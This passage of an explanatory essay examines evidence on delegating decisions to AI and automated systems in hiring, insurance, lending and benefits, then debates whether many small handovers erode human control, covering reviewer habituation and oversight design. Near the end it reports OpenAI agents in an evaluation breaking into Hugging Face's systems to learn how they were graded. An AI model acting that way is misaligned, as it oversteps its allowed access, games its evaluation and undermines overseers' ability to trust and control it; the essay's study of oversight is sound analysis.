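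More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI rated most of them. It also said the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. If those counts are right, fewer than one in five of the employers had turned it on. The matching outcomes are weaker evidence, because most applicants anywhere are rejected or hear nothing. Lin will hear both sides on March 9, 2027.

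### What managers told surveys

The Workday tools disputed in the lawsuit aren't agents, and the case covers applications going back to September 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Surveys of managers cover technology closer to that of 2025, because the AI tools managers can use without their employer's involvement are mostly chatbots.

The most widely reported survey was *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, from Resume Builder, a website that helps people write résumés. It covered 1,342 US managers with direct reports. Six in ten said they relied on AI for decisions about those employees. Of those who did, 78% used it for raises, 77% for promotions, 66% for layoffs and 64% for dismissals. More than one in five said they frequently let AI make the final decision without human input.

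These percentages are smaller as shares of all managers surveyed. Resume Builder's figures for raises and dismissals cover only the managers who use AI in this way, so 64% for dismissals is about 38% of everyone surveyed. If the "one in five" has the same base, it is about 12%, or roughly 160 people. The Ohio Society of CPAs' *Survey* (2025) instead starts from the six in ten who use AI at work at all and puts the share of them who use it for decisions about their staff at 94%, which would lower the results a little further.

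According to Law and the Workplace's *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), most of the managers said they used AI only to help them decide. The survey's wording makes the other managers' answers hard to interpret. A manager who describes five employees to a chatbot, asks who deserves a raise and follows the answer might say that AI decided without human input. The same manager might instead say there was human input, because they chose what to tell the chatbot and approved the result.

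Even with these problems, the survey is some evidence of delegation, because managers have little reason to claim falsely that a chatbot fires people for them. Only 32% of those using AI to manage staff had formal training in doing so ethically. But an online survey from a company that benefits from alarming headlines is a poor basis for an exact estimate. I would be surprised if the true share were zero, and almost as surprised if it were one in five.

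*3 in 5 Managers Use AI To Decide Who Gets Laid Off* reports more dramatic results from a later survey. In July 2026, ResumeTemplates.com surveyed 1,000 managers who used AI and worked at companies with more than 500 employees. It found that 59% used AI to help decide layoffs, and that two in five had let it make a layoff decision with no human review. If that is a share of all 1,000, about two-thirds of the managers who used AI for layoffs had let it make at least one layoff decision alone. This is hard to believe of large companies, where lawyers and personnel departments usually check a layoff list. The two surveys can't show a rise between 2025 and 2026, because the second excluded managers who didn't use AI.

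Vendors' surveys of hiring have similar problems. Sellers cites one from MyPerfectResume in which half of employers using AI said their tools automatically rejected "up to 50%" of applications before a person saw them. That answer would fit an employer whose software rejects 1% of applications, or one whose only automatic rejections come from a question about work permits.

### Insurers and denied care

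In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system the health insurer Cigna used to check whether a test or procedure was on its list of those covered for a patient's diagnosis. A company doctor had to sign each denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 decisions take about 100 hours. A doctor can't even open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the program's match settled the claim, although the doctor could have overruled it. Cigna objected that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it applied to payment for care patients had already received. Both points may be correct, but a decision that leaves a patient with a bill is still consequential. The figures come from internal documents that reporters obtained, which makes them stronger evidence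 than an allegation, although no court has confirmed them.

Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, in November 2023 over its use of a tool called nH Predict. The tool compares patients with records of earlier ones and predicts how many days of care they will need after leaving hospital. The families alleged that the company used these predictions in place of doctors' judgment to end payment for care. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides staff and families, and that its doctors make the decisions under Medicare's rules.

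The complaint's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base this on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, but they also say only about 0.2% of patients appeal. With 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate doesn't show whether many or few of the other 99,800 denials were mistakes. It does show that reviewers often disagreed with the company on the denials they reviewed.

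In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract continue, because UnitedHealth's policy documents had told patients that its clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The ruling left open whether a physician or the software decided, which is almost exactly the question of delegation.

A target reported by the health news site STAT may help explain why staff rarely disagreed with the tool. In 2023, managers at naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind it, told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. For one patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, that allowed a difference of less than five hours. Employees could in theory recommend more care, but they risked missing their target each time.

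### Loans and public benefits

Automated lending is routine enough that companies advertise it. Upstart, an online lending platform, told investors that about nine in ten of the loans it arranged in 2025 were fully automated. It delegates these loans to machine-learning models, which are older than ChatGPT. The models assess the applicant and set the price, and no Upstart employee steps in before the money arrives. The figure covers only people who got loans, so it doesn't show how many rejected applications a person reviewed.

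Regulators have looked mainly at whether such systems are fair. In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that its examiners had found some credit card lenders, which it didn't name, using scoring models with more than a thousand inputs, and that Black and Hispanic applicants fared worse under some of these models. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, including that it used a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. A settlement doesn't prove the allegations, and whoever wrote such a rule would have made the decision to refuse those applicants.

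The best-documented case in public benefits is Michigan's. From October 2013 to August 2015, a system called MiDAS compared unemployment claims with employers' records and issued findings of fraud, which brought heavy penalties. In a 2018 account for *IEEE Spectrum*, Robert Charette gives the results of the state's later review:

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
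| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In the first group, nobody judged the case before the state accused the claimant. The state's own review established this, whereas the claims against Workday and UnitedHealth have not been proved in the same way. In the second group, staff seem to have caught some of the errors, although they may have handled a different kind of case. They still approved almost 10,000 false accusations.

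Government inventories show where similar risks might exist today, but not how officials use the systems. In December 2024, US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI and classed 227 as affecting people's rights or safety. In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced that category with "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects. An agency can list a tool as high-impact whether officials review every case or none, so the number of entries doesn't show how many tools are used without review.

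### Nominal approval and override rates

Cigna's doctors gave what could be called nominal approval, in which a person signs but has too little time, information or incentive to disagree. The signature makes it look as if the system only assisted a human decision. Even though a real person gives it, nominal approval can involve as little review as the approvals that agents submitted through the technical lead's account at Bashi AI.

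In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman whose bank had refused her a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a low score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Article 22 of the GDPR can therefore still apply when a bank employee signs the refusal.

The override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer rejects the software's recommendation, is one test of whether human approval is only nominal. From 2014, Polish job centers used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1% of cases, one of the lowest override rates recorded. Jędrzej Niklas, who studied the system with the Panoptykon Foundation, attributed this to clerks' lack of time, fear of repercussions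 from supervisors and belief that the program was objective.

That explanation is convincing because it doesn't rest on the low rate alone. Reviewers also agree with software that is usually right. The rate depends on how often the software is wrong and how well the reviewer spots it:

*override rate = (share wrong × share of wrong results overridden) + (share right × share of right results overridden)*

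Here are two invented benefit offices that each process 1,000 cases:

| | Careful office | Careless office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff override | 18 | 20 |
| Right recommendations that staff override | 5 | 3 |
| Override rate | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Wrong recommendations that take effect | 2 | 180 |

An inspector couldn't distinguish these offices by override rate alone. The inspector would also need to find out which recommendations were wrong, either by having experts decide a sample of cases again or by planting known errors.

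In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate, and a program shows them a risk score for each. For a time, a technical fault made the program display some scores incorrectly. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they couldn't see that it was. The workers had other information about the family and used it, so their approval was more than a formality.

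People with less information do worse. In a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job candidates with advice from a simulated AI. Without the advice, participants picked white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the advice strongly favored one race, they followed it up to 90% of the time. Recruiters might be more independent because, unlike the participants, they have a stake in the result and meet real applicants. But a recruiter with hundreds of applications may not know much more about each applicant than the participants did.

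Incentives can make reviewers more or less likely to override an AI. A clerk who must justify each override in writing, but not each agreement, will probably override less. Medicare's WISeR program, which began in January 2026, allows only a clinician to refuse a treatment that its AI tools have flagged. But it also pays the companies that employ these clinicians and run the reviews a share of the money they save, which gives the companies a reason to prefer refusals.

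### Personal decisions on Claude.ai

People can also hand over decisions about their own lives to AI, with no employer or insurer involved. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for this to happen. They separated three kinds:

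| Kind of potential | What happens | Severe example | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI could lead a person to false beliefs | It confirms that a government plot exists | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | A person leaves moral judgments to the AI | A user trusts only its ethical guidance | None found |
| Action distortion | A person leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the AI | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.018% |

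Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Reality distortion was the most common at 0.076%, which would be about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. It has the least to do with delegation, since a person can hold a false belief and still make every decision. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, action distortion was more common than reality distortion, with 13,172 conversations analyzed compared with 7,200.

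In many of these, Claude wrote complete messages to a partner or a relative, and the user replied with something like "perfect" or "I'll send this". The user still pressed send, so this is another case of nominal approval. Some people came back to say they regretted the message and that it hadn't sounded like them. The 0.018% is probably too low because it leaves out people who had regrets but never returned.

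Here too, a language model rated the severity of the conversations. In a check against human labels, over 95% of its ratings were within one severity level, which is a loose standard because one level separates moderate from severe. The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The figures are good enough to show that severe cases were rare, but too imprecise to give an exact rate.

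To look for changes over time, the researchers sampled more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Anthropic keeps these conversations longer than others. The share with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, sharply around June, but stayed below 10%. The same model rated the conversations every month, so a change of rater can't explain the rise, though it might explain some of the Economic Index's swings.

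The rise has several other possible explanations. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out in May 2025, but the rise was gradual over months, and a new model should have had a more sudden effect. People began to discuss relationships and health more often, but the share also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations.

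The rise could even come from Claude getting better at other things. For example, out of 1,000 rated conversations, 30 might have disempowerment potential and 400 might be complaints about failed tasks. If a better model cut the complaints to 100 and nothing else changed, the same 30 conversations would make up 4.3% of the total instead of 3%. Sharma and colleagues say they can't attribute the increase to any one cause, and it doesn't establish that people gave up more decisions.

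For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. But conversations with signs that people had acted against their values got a far lower share. People seem to enjoy being told what to do until it turns out badly, and a company that trained its models only on quick ratings might encourage the habit.

### Systems that the adoption figures missed

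Software development made up about 40% of the Claude.ai conversations, but fewer than 1% of the software conversations had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. People therefore handed over the fewest personal decisions in the subject that dominated the 2025 adoption figures.

The institutional cases support the same conclusion. None of the main systems fits McKinsey's definition of an agent, because none plans and carries out a series of steps.

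| System | Kind of software | Who could overrule it | Evidence that nobody judged individual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Automated matching of records | Agency staff, but often only after the accusation | Proved by the state's review |
| Upstart | Machine-learning credit models | Nobody at Upstart before the loan, in automated cases | Reported by the company |
| Cigna's PxDx | Matching against a list | A company doctor | Strong, from internal documents |
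| nH Predict | Prediction from past patients | Staff and company doctors | Alleged |
| Candidate Skills Match | AI that compares skills | The employer's recruiters | Alleged |

An insurer that used only PxDx could have honestly told McKinsey in 2025 that it had no agents and the Census Bureau that it didn't use AI.

The adoption figures are therefore a poor guide to where delegation happened. MiDAS and PxDx show that institutions let software decide long before language models arrived, but not whether the practice grew in 2025. To find out, someone would have to follow one kind of decision, such as refusals of rehabilitation care, and count how many a person properly judged before and after the insurer brought in a language model. It would be new delegation if the model replaced a nurse who used to read the file, but little would have changed for the patient if it replaced an old matching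 program.

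## Whether many small handovers add up to lost control

Michigan's unemployment agency and Cigna each put a program in charge of one kind of decision. Some researchers worry that people could lose control without any such step, by handing over thousands of small tasks, each for a good reason, and later finding that they can't change the overall result. Critics reply that people can give up most of the work and still keep the power to inspect it, stop it and set its aims. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives more support to the claim that people are handing over many small tasks than to the claim that they are losing control of the result.

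### How small choices could accumulate

Suppose a company that rents out apartments uses a coding agent to maintain the program that screens applicants. At first the agent makes a few choices that nobody examines, such as how to treat a blank income box. A year later it changes the program so often that the company's two programmers can only skim its work. One of them leaves, and the other no longer knows why some applicants rank above others. A manager who suspects that the rankings are unfair has to ask the agent to explain them and can't check the answer. AI is now in effect choosing the tenants, though nobody at the company decided that it should. The company could return to slower, closely checked changes, but it might lose applicants to a rival that already answers them within the hour.

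*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general argument that each decision to delegate can be reasonable while the combined effect weakens the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives. It counts control as lost only if people permanently lose the practical ability to shape important objectives, contest decisions and change the rules under which AI works, so dependence on AI and temporary delegation don't qualify. The rental company is far from this, since its owners could switch the program off and hire someone to write a new one. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason why many organizations would be unable or unwilling to do that.

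Kulveit and colleagues think competition is the main reason. They expect AI to become better and faster than people at choosing investments, running supply chains and allocating resources. A firm that kept strict human oversight would then fall behind firms that gave AI substantial control, perhaps until it could no longer compete. Firms and workers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, so people able to do the work could become scarce before AI had fully taken it over. This might be hard to notice, because the economy could grow and people could become richer while they made a smaller share of economic decisions.

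Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the people in those teams let AI make choices that don't reflect their values, and the teams still win because they are more efficient, important work could drift away from what people want. A count of jobs that involve a person would not show this change, because every team would still include a human.

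Large numbers of small actions also make a rare disaster more likely. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, use a standard formula for this:

*chance of at least one irreversible loss = 1 − (1 − chance per action)ᴺ*

If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible loss, the risk of at least one such loss is 0.1% over a thousand actions and 63% over a million. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but agents built on the same model may make the same mistake together, in which case losses would be rarer and larger. The calculation applies equally to people, who also make irreversible mistakes. The accumulating risk is a good reason to reserve irreversible decisions for people, as Shu and Wei propose, but it isn't evidence that control is passing to AI.

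### The case that people keep control

The best-known opposing case is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations change slowly and take more care where errors have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about 50 ways institutions use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk scores, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. As one reason for caution, they cite a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

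The age of these methods says little about delegation, though, since MiDAS and PxDx were simple programs too.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main claim is that supervising AI is a form of control, and that it will make up a growing share of human work. They compare this shift to the one in factories, where people who once made things by hand now program robots, monitor assembly lines and deal with breakdowns. In September 2025 they restated the thesis in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that because risks arise when organizations deploy AI, people have many opportunities to shape what it does.

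In June, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) applied the idea to coding agents in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They divide software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and taking responsibility for what is released, and argue that AI has compressed only the writing. Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, in which agents increased lines written eightfold but releases by only 30%.

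The study suggests that people were still limiting what reached users. But unless developers threw most of the extra code away, the average release contained about six times as much new code as before (eight divided by 1.3), so people had far more to check.

### Oversight without approving every step

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat human approval of every AI action as an extreme form of oversight. In most settings, they write, it either becomes a formality or loses out to a less safe alternative. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about competition, but they expect firms that drop step-by-step approval to cede control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to replace it with audits, live monitoring, narrow permissions, automatic cut-offs and actions that people can undo.

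On one view, a person can delegate many individual choices and remain in control overall, much as a driving instructor lets the learner steer but keeps a foot near a second brake.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe three oversight practices, which are auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it. According to a primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, effective oversight requires people to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have meaningful control over it, and intervene in time. Intervention is meaningful only if the other three conditions are met.

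Monitoring an agent, like approving its actions, depends on people knowing enough to judge its work. If they lose that knowledge, both safeguards fail because people can't tell when something is about to go wrong.

### When output triples and review hours don't

Suppose a coding agent proposes 40 changes a week, a team has 20 hours to review them, and the agent's output then triples. One change in 20 has a serious fault, both before and after the increase. A 30-minute review catches 80% of these faults, and a 10-minute review catches 40%. Reviewers never reject a good change.

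| Each week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 40 | 120 |
| Review time per change | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Changes with a serious fault | 2 | 6 |
| Faults caught | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Faults missed | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Share of changes rejected | 4% | 2% |

Output has tripled, but missed faults have risen ninefold. The reviewers work the same hours and catch more faults than before, so they may well feel the system is working.

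If the team kept spending 30 minutes on each change, 80 changes a week would go unreviewed, and the queue would reach 320 after four weeks. Tripling review time to 60 hours a week would solve the problem but take 40 more hours of staff time. Capping the agent at 40 changes a week would require no extra review time, but the team would lose the additional output, which is hard to accept if a competitor has no cap.

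The team could also sort the changes by risk. Perhaps 12 of the 120 affect payments, private data or the rules for accepting customers. Reviewers could spend 45 minutes on each of those, or nine hours in total. They could spend another nine hours reading a random 18 of the remaining 108, at half an hour each, and keep the last two hours for problems that automatic tests or AI reviewers flag. The other 90 changes would go live without a person judging them. Those decisions would be delegated, but the team would have chosen which kinds to delegate, and it could use the random sample to estimate roughly how many faults were getting through.

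The plan depends on who sorts the changes. A line of code that handles a blank income box can look routine, and if an agent does the sorting, AI is choosing which of its own decisions people see.

Developers have proposed similar arrangements. Agarwal and colleagues analyzed 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, and found writers who recommend human approval only for changes that matter. Basing approval on risk can reduce the delay caused by requiring it for every change. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a commentary on Martin Fowler's software website, also recommends directing human input to where it is most important.

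Anthropic had almost the same problem as in the example. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and review had become a bottleneck. In response, the company used agents to review nearly every pull request, and it began offering them to customers on March 9, 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and people still decided whether to approve.

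More comments probably meant that Anthropic found more faults, but they don't show whether its engineers read the code more closely or relied on the agents to tell them where to look. Anthropic also sells the product, so it had an interest in showing a large improvement.

An OpenAI team handed over more, including almost all code review, which agents now do for one another. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* explains that human checking had become the team's bottleneck. People may still review a pull request but don't have to. The team wrote no code by hand, and its product passed a million lines after five months. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that shipping mission-critical code without fully testing and understanding it would threaten a software team's survival. OpenAI's product may not be mission-critical, and agents did test it, but the case shows that a capable team will stop requiring human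 review when it slows them down.

### Whether reviewers pay less attention

The rejection rate in the example halves even though the agent's work is no better. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a similar pattern in real reviews. They studied 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. From the first tenth to the last, the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict.

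In January 2025, people's pull requests in these projects were approved more often than agents', but by June the approval rate for agents' pull requests was about ten percentage points higher, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient with everyone. Agents' changes weren't getting smaller either.

But reviewers would also request fewer changes if agents wrote better code. In the example, the rejection rate would fall to 2% if the agent produced half as many faulty changes and reviewers still caught 80% of them. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and the agents were updated during the period. The researchers favor habituation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But better code needs fewer comments too, so this is weak support for habituation.

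The stronger evidence is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. If improved agents were the cause, the date should have mattered more. But experienced reviewers may have learned to give agents clearer instructions, which would improve the code they later saw.

A second attempt to measure habituation used the wording of reviews. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that reviewers' later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would explain, and used such differences to train a classifier meant as an early warning. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.74, where 1 would mean catching every case with no false alarms. The paper also reports a 6.1-point rise in approvals, identical to the average rise per reviewer in Yu and colleagues' study, so the two papers probably share much of their data. A warning from the classifier could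 be useful, but showing that the reviewer had become careless would still require a count of missed faults.

Agarwal and colleagues found that more agent pull requests were getting some human review by early 2026. Reviewers could still have become habituated, since they may have looked at more changes while paying less attention to each.

### Which skills people need to keep

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are when it fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this irony of automation applies to agents, and that overseeing them weakens the abilities oversight requires. They cite research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.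 These shortcuts save time but fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests are incomplete.

Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar loop, based on developers' accounts. Heavy workloads lead to shallow reviews (one writer described overloaded engineers as "skimming, not reading"). Reviewers then learn less and become worse at reviewing later changes. The researchers present this as a theory to test because their sources are opinions, not observations of people at work.

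There is still little evidence that coding agents cause lasting skill loss. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of the research it draws on concerns chatbots or older automation. Balepur and colleagues' experiment, in which people had to extend agent-built programs alone, is more direct. But people who fail to understand one program have not necessarily lost the ability to understand programs, and they can learn how that program works by studying its code.

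Not every lost skill reduces people's control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars, which few people can do now that they have GPS. A programmer at the rental company could forget the details of a programming language without losing control of the screening program. The company still needs someone who understands how the program ranks applicants and would recognize an unfair result.

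Mitchell and colleagues suggest training overseers to recognize fatigue, rotating them and building pauses into agents' work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also recommends some friction, so that people keep more than nominal authority. These measures are sensible, but they take up reviewers' time, and the team in the example has none left.

### Competition and the ability to take work back

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that firms have often competed by cutting corners on safety. They argue that this stopped in meatpacking, mining, aviation and other industries once regulation made companies bear the costs. They also point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did better than its more aggressive rivals. Cruise lost its license and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

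This is evidence against the idea that the least careful firm always wins. But a car crash is public, and a regulator can take a license away. When an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for care, usually only the patient has reason to suspect it, and few patients appeal. The insurer keeps the savings, so competition could still reward weak oversight in insurance. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies enriched by AI could use their money to influence regulation, which would weaken the remedy that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

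In 2026, during an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that known control methods would have prevented this. But the incident led the two Princeton researchers to revise part of their view, and they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

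The admission weakens their case, which depends on organizations using the controls they have. But the incident isn't an example of small handovers adding up, because the agents broke through limits and nobody had given them the authority. Kapoor and Narayanan also note that people discovered such behavior while agents were still far from causing serious harm, and that the public reacted fiercely. Such a strong reaction to small harms shows that society has some capacity to correct course.

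Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) keep the main thesis in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still expect human and organizational change to set the pace, and they want more effort to help society absorb failures. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, makes an exception for a sudden break with past trends, such as AI that rapidly improves itself.

Companies could still take work back from AI in 2025. Klarna started hiring people again when quality fell, and Salesforce began recommending fixed rules for critical actions. Both reversed course within a few years, while they still had people who knew how to do the work.

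Reversing a long series of changes may be much harder than reversing any one of them. The rental company could undo any one of the agent's 10,000 changes, but undoing all of them would remove features that its staff and tenants now depend on, and the programmer who understood the old version has left. Anthropic rated only 0.8% of agent actions irreversible, but that figure can't measure this kind of dependence. A better check would be to turn the agent off for a week and see whether the staff could maintain the program.

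### Observations that would favor each side

| What to observe | Would suggest people are losing control | Would suggest people are keeping it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often reviewers reject agents' work | Rejections fall while the error rate stays the same | Rejections and errors fall together | Yu and colleagues measured approvals but not errors |
| Budgets and hiring | Agents commit large sums or choose staff, and nobody checks | Agents make proposals that people often change | Surveys and individual cases, but no systematic count |
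| Working without the agent | Staff can't explain or repair what it built | Staff do both regularly | Small experiments |
| Competition | Careful firms lose business to careless ones | Careless firms pay for their failures | A few industries, including self-driving cars |

Researchers could tell a better agent from a less attentive reviewer by planting known faults in the agent's changes. Neither of the 2026 habituation studies could do this, because both used records of past reviews.

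An agent that can spend $50 on computing time technically has a budget, but one that small hardly matters. A useful record of agents' spending would include the size of each commitment, whether a person could have canceled it, and how often anyone did. Narayanan and Kapoor say one of the most critical gaps in the data is the inability to detect a rise in poorly supervised, high-stakes use of AI.

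An organization's response to bad results would be even more informative. If the team in the example learned that it was missing nine times as many faults and then slowed the agent down or hired reviewers, it would be in control despite months of weak oversight. If it instead carried on because it felt its competitors left it no choice, it would be in the position Kulveit and colleagues describe.
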